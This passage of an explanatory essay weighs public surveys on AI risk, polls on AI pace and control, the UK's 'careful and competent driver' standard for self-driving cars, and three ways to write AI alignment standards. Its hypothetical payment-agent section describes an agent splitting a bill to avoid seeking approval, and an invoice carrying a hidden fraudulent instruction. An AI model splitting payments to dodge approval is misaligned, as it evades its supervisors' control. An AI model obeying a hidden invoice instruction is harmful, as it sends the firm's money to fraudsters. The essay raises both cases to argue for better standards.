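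The assumptions are less certain. About two-thirds of the 44 million comes from the 0.38% estimate for extinction, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. Other experts may also see the danger differently. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that they mostly aren't. Still, even if the forecasts were 100 times too high, AI would be about 40 times as dangerous as flying.

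The Dreamliner comparison is also misleading. Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but the calculation spreads a possible future disaster evenly over 75 years. The forecasters' figures imply a 98% chance that the catastrophe never happens.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by aviation safety. They may have meant only "very safe", or been thinking of inspectors and crash investigations more than a number. Even a number could refer to either the risk per use or the total deaths per year. If a chatbot had a billion conversations a day and each carried aviation's risk per flight, it would kill about 33 people a day, or 12,000 a year. Matching aviation's yearly total would allow only 150 deaths a year. For the risk of catastrophe to match that total, the chance of one by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 200,000, far too small for anyone to verify.

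Respondents were less strict when the risk came with large benefits, though half still wouldn't accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. By the method above, that risk is about 2,000 times aviation's. If the other half would accept it, at least 44% of respondents expected aviation-level safety but would accept this much higher risk for those benefits.

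Noetel also reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. These questions do include a tradeoff, but people may find it easier to postpone something they have never had than to give up something they use.

### Polls on pace and control

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 about "superhuman AI", defined as systems that far exceed the best humans at almost every mental task. Of those surveyed, 64% said that such AI should never be developed, or not until someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, published the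 survey.

The description may have influenced these answers. Respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". But they also read about "enormous benefits", so the description wasn't one-sided.

Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. They rated each policy separately, so at least a third must have supported both. The pause figure doesn't show how many would choose a pause over regulation.

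Pollsters who are not campaigning on the issue have found similar unease. In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too fast and 8% too slow. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar 63% from February, although Pew also let people say they weren't sure. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans held this view.

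In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same of protecting workers, though respondents could call every goal on the list very important. In a Fox News poll, where voters had to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But they split almost evenly over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI.

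These polls show that most Americans want more caution, but they don't measure how safe people think a system must be. Someone might say AI is developing "too fast" because they worry about jobs, electricity bills or extinction, and each worry calls for a different rule.

### What people say and what they use

Public support can fall sharply when pollsters mention a cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported building a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. Support for strict safety rules might fall similarly if pollsters said the rules would make a chatbot more expensive or delay a new medicine.

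People who say they distrust AI keep using it. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of US adults use chatbots every day, though more adults expect AI to harm them than to help them. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that half of people in Australia use AI regularly despite low trust in it.

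People who use chatbots can still sincerely worry that AI will cause a catastrophe. A woman who stops using a chatbot loses its help with her letters, but she doesn't noticeably reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Only a rule that binds the developers could do that. She can consistently use the chatbot and vote for the rule, much as a driver can want lower speed limits. Her use does show that she accepts the chatbot's ordinary mistakes, at least on tasks where she can catch them.

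### Three ways to write a standard

An alignment standard is a requirement on how reliably an AI system must act as people intend and within the limits they set. Regulators can write one in at least three ways:

- A human benchmark requires the system to do at least as well as a certain kind of person.
- An absolute limit caps the rate or amount of harm, whatever people achieve. The comparison with aviation is of this kind.
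- Process conditions govern how a company builds and runs the system. They might require independent tests, an explanation for each decision and a named person who is responsible.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

A safety standard based on human driving depends heavily on which human driver it uses. The Law Commissions, which advised on the act, considered three benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and the average driver. A few terrible drivers can push the average crash rate up, so a car that only matched the average could still crash more often than most drivers do.

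The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out the detailed principles in draft. It proposes holding the cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver and no higher, because nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and because extra demands would delay the cars and their benefits. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

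The department decided against a numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce reliable statistics, police collision records are sometimes incomplete, and crash figures are available only after a car is on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and staying within the limits of the car's design. Examiners can test these behaviours before a car carries passengers. But a car could pass every test and still crash too often in situations that nobody thought to test, so the government will also have to monitor results each year.

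### What the British public made of it

For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people discussed "careful and competent" as a benchmark for self-driving vehicles in six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The share of those surveyed who thought the benchmark was reasonable rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. People accepted it only once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. The sample was small and unrepresentative.

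Participants disagreed on how much higher the standard should be. One thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted cars to match the top 5%. The researchers recommend explaining the benchmark as the standard of "the very best drivers", but the draft principles say only that it is higher than the average across all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Some of the support may therefore be for a stricter standard than the government has proposed.

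When participants discussed a crash, they also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. By that standard, a car as safe as a human driver would have to be nearly perfect. Underestimating the harm that human drivers cause could also raise the standard. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 92% of people in a UK survey underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. Their average guess was less than half the true figure. Someone who believes that guess and wants automated cars to be "as safe as humans" is asking for cars that are more than twice as safe as human drivers.

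Asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world figures on crashes and injuries, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Noetel also found that nine in ten Australians said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. Much of what reassures people is knowing that someone other than the company has checked, though they may talk about a level of safety.

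### An agent that pays the bills

A hypothetical firm shows how much the form of a standard matters. Suppose it makes 100,000 payments a year and wants an AI agent to handle them. Careful clerks would get the account or the amount wrong in 100 of these payments, so the human benchmark allows the agent 100 wrong payments a year. Suppose an absolute limit allows 10. The process conditions require independent testing, a cap on each payment, a recorded reason for each one and a named manager who can stop the agent.

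| Agent | Wrong payments a year | Meets process conditions | Human benchmark | Absolute limit | Process conditions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | No | Permits it | Forbids it | Forbid it |
| B | 5 | No | Permits it | Permits it | Forbid it |
| C | 150 | Yes | Forbids it | Forbids it | Permit it |

If the firm used only process conditions, it would accept the agent that makes the most mistakes. The absolute limit would rule out two of the agents, but also the careful clerks, and checking that an agent meets it takes time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes no more than 10 mistakes in 100,000 payments, the firm would need about 30,000 payments in a row without a mistake, which would take nearly four months. Showing that it makes no more than one in 30 million, the aviation figure, would take about 900 years.

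Counting mistakes also ignores their size. One of agent B's five errors might be a transfer of £2 million to a fraudster who hid an instruction in an invoice, and the same trick might work at every other firm that uses the agent. A limit on the total money lost would account for such losses better than a limit on the number of errors.

An agent can also break its limits without causing any loss. Suppose it may pay up to £10,000 at a time without approval, and it splits a £15,000 bill in two to avoid asking. The supplier gets the right amount and nobody is worse off, so neither an error count nor a limit on losses would detect the breach. But the agent has evaded its supervisors, which an alignment standard should prevent. Process conditions would reveal this if somebody read the records. A human benchmark would detect it only if it described how a careful person behaves as well as the results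 they get, as the British draft does.

The three forms work better together. The firm could require the process conditions before the agent starts, suspend it if it does worse than careful clerks, and cap how much it can lose in a day. Self-driving cars in Britain will probably face a similar mixture, because a planned United Nations regulation would add rules for how manufacturers manage, test and document safety.

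### What the experiments predict

Researchers designed the experiments on blame and trust to explain individual judgements, so any forecast of political demands from them is an inference.

People judge a machine more harshly than a person for harm that looks accidental, and they readily generalise from one machine to others. This suggests that the public will demand strict standards after visible physical accidents. Events so far are consistent with that prediction. Automotive World (2024) reports that Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off a quarter of its staff after their notorious crashes. In 2026 the Trump administration, which has resisted slowing AI development in general, began work on new safety requirements for self-driving cars in response to mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking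 Push* (2026).

But these are reactions by companies and officials, who may have acted because the faults were real. Polls that asked the same question about standards shortly before and after a crash would be better evidence.

Public demands on AI may be too weak for diffuse harms such as discrimination, since people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* describes a survey of 1,141 Australians in early 2024 whose results are consistent with this. Respondents worried most about AI acting unsafely, people misusing it and job losses, and least about surveillance and bias in AI decisions.

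But people do object to some diffuse harms. Americans want their government to protect workers from AI about as much as they want it to keep AI under human control. In the Politico poll, 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern. These harms are spread across millions of people, but anyone can picture losing a job or opening a larger bill. A woman rejected by a hiring program because of her age, however, may never find out why. The prediction is therefore more plausible for harms that victims can't see than for diffuse harms in general. Lawmakers can still act without public anger, as Colorado's did on discrimination.

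It is harder to predict whether demands will soften as AI becomes familiar. Participants in the British workshops expected to want much more proof before self-driving cars arrived than afterwards, and one pointed out that people board planes without asking for the data. Riding in a semi-automated car also made people trust such cars more. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans' opinion of AI in general was getting worse even as they used it more.
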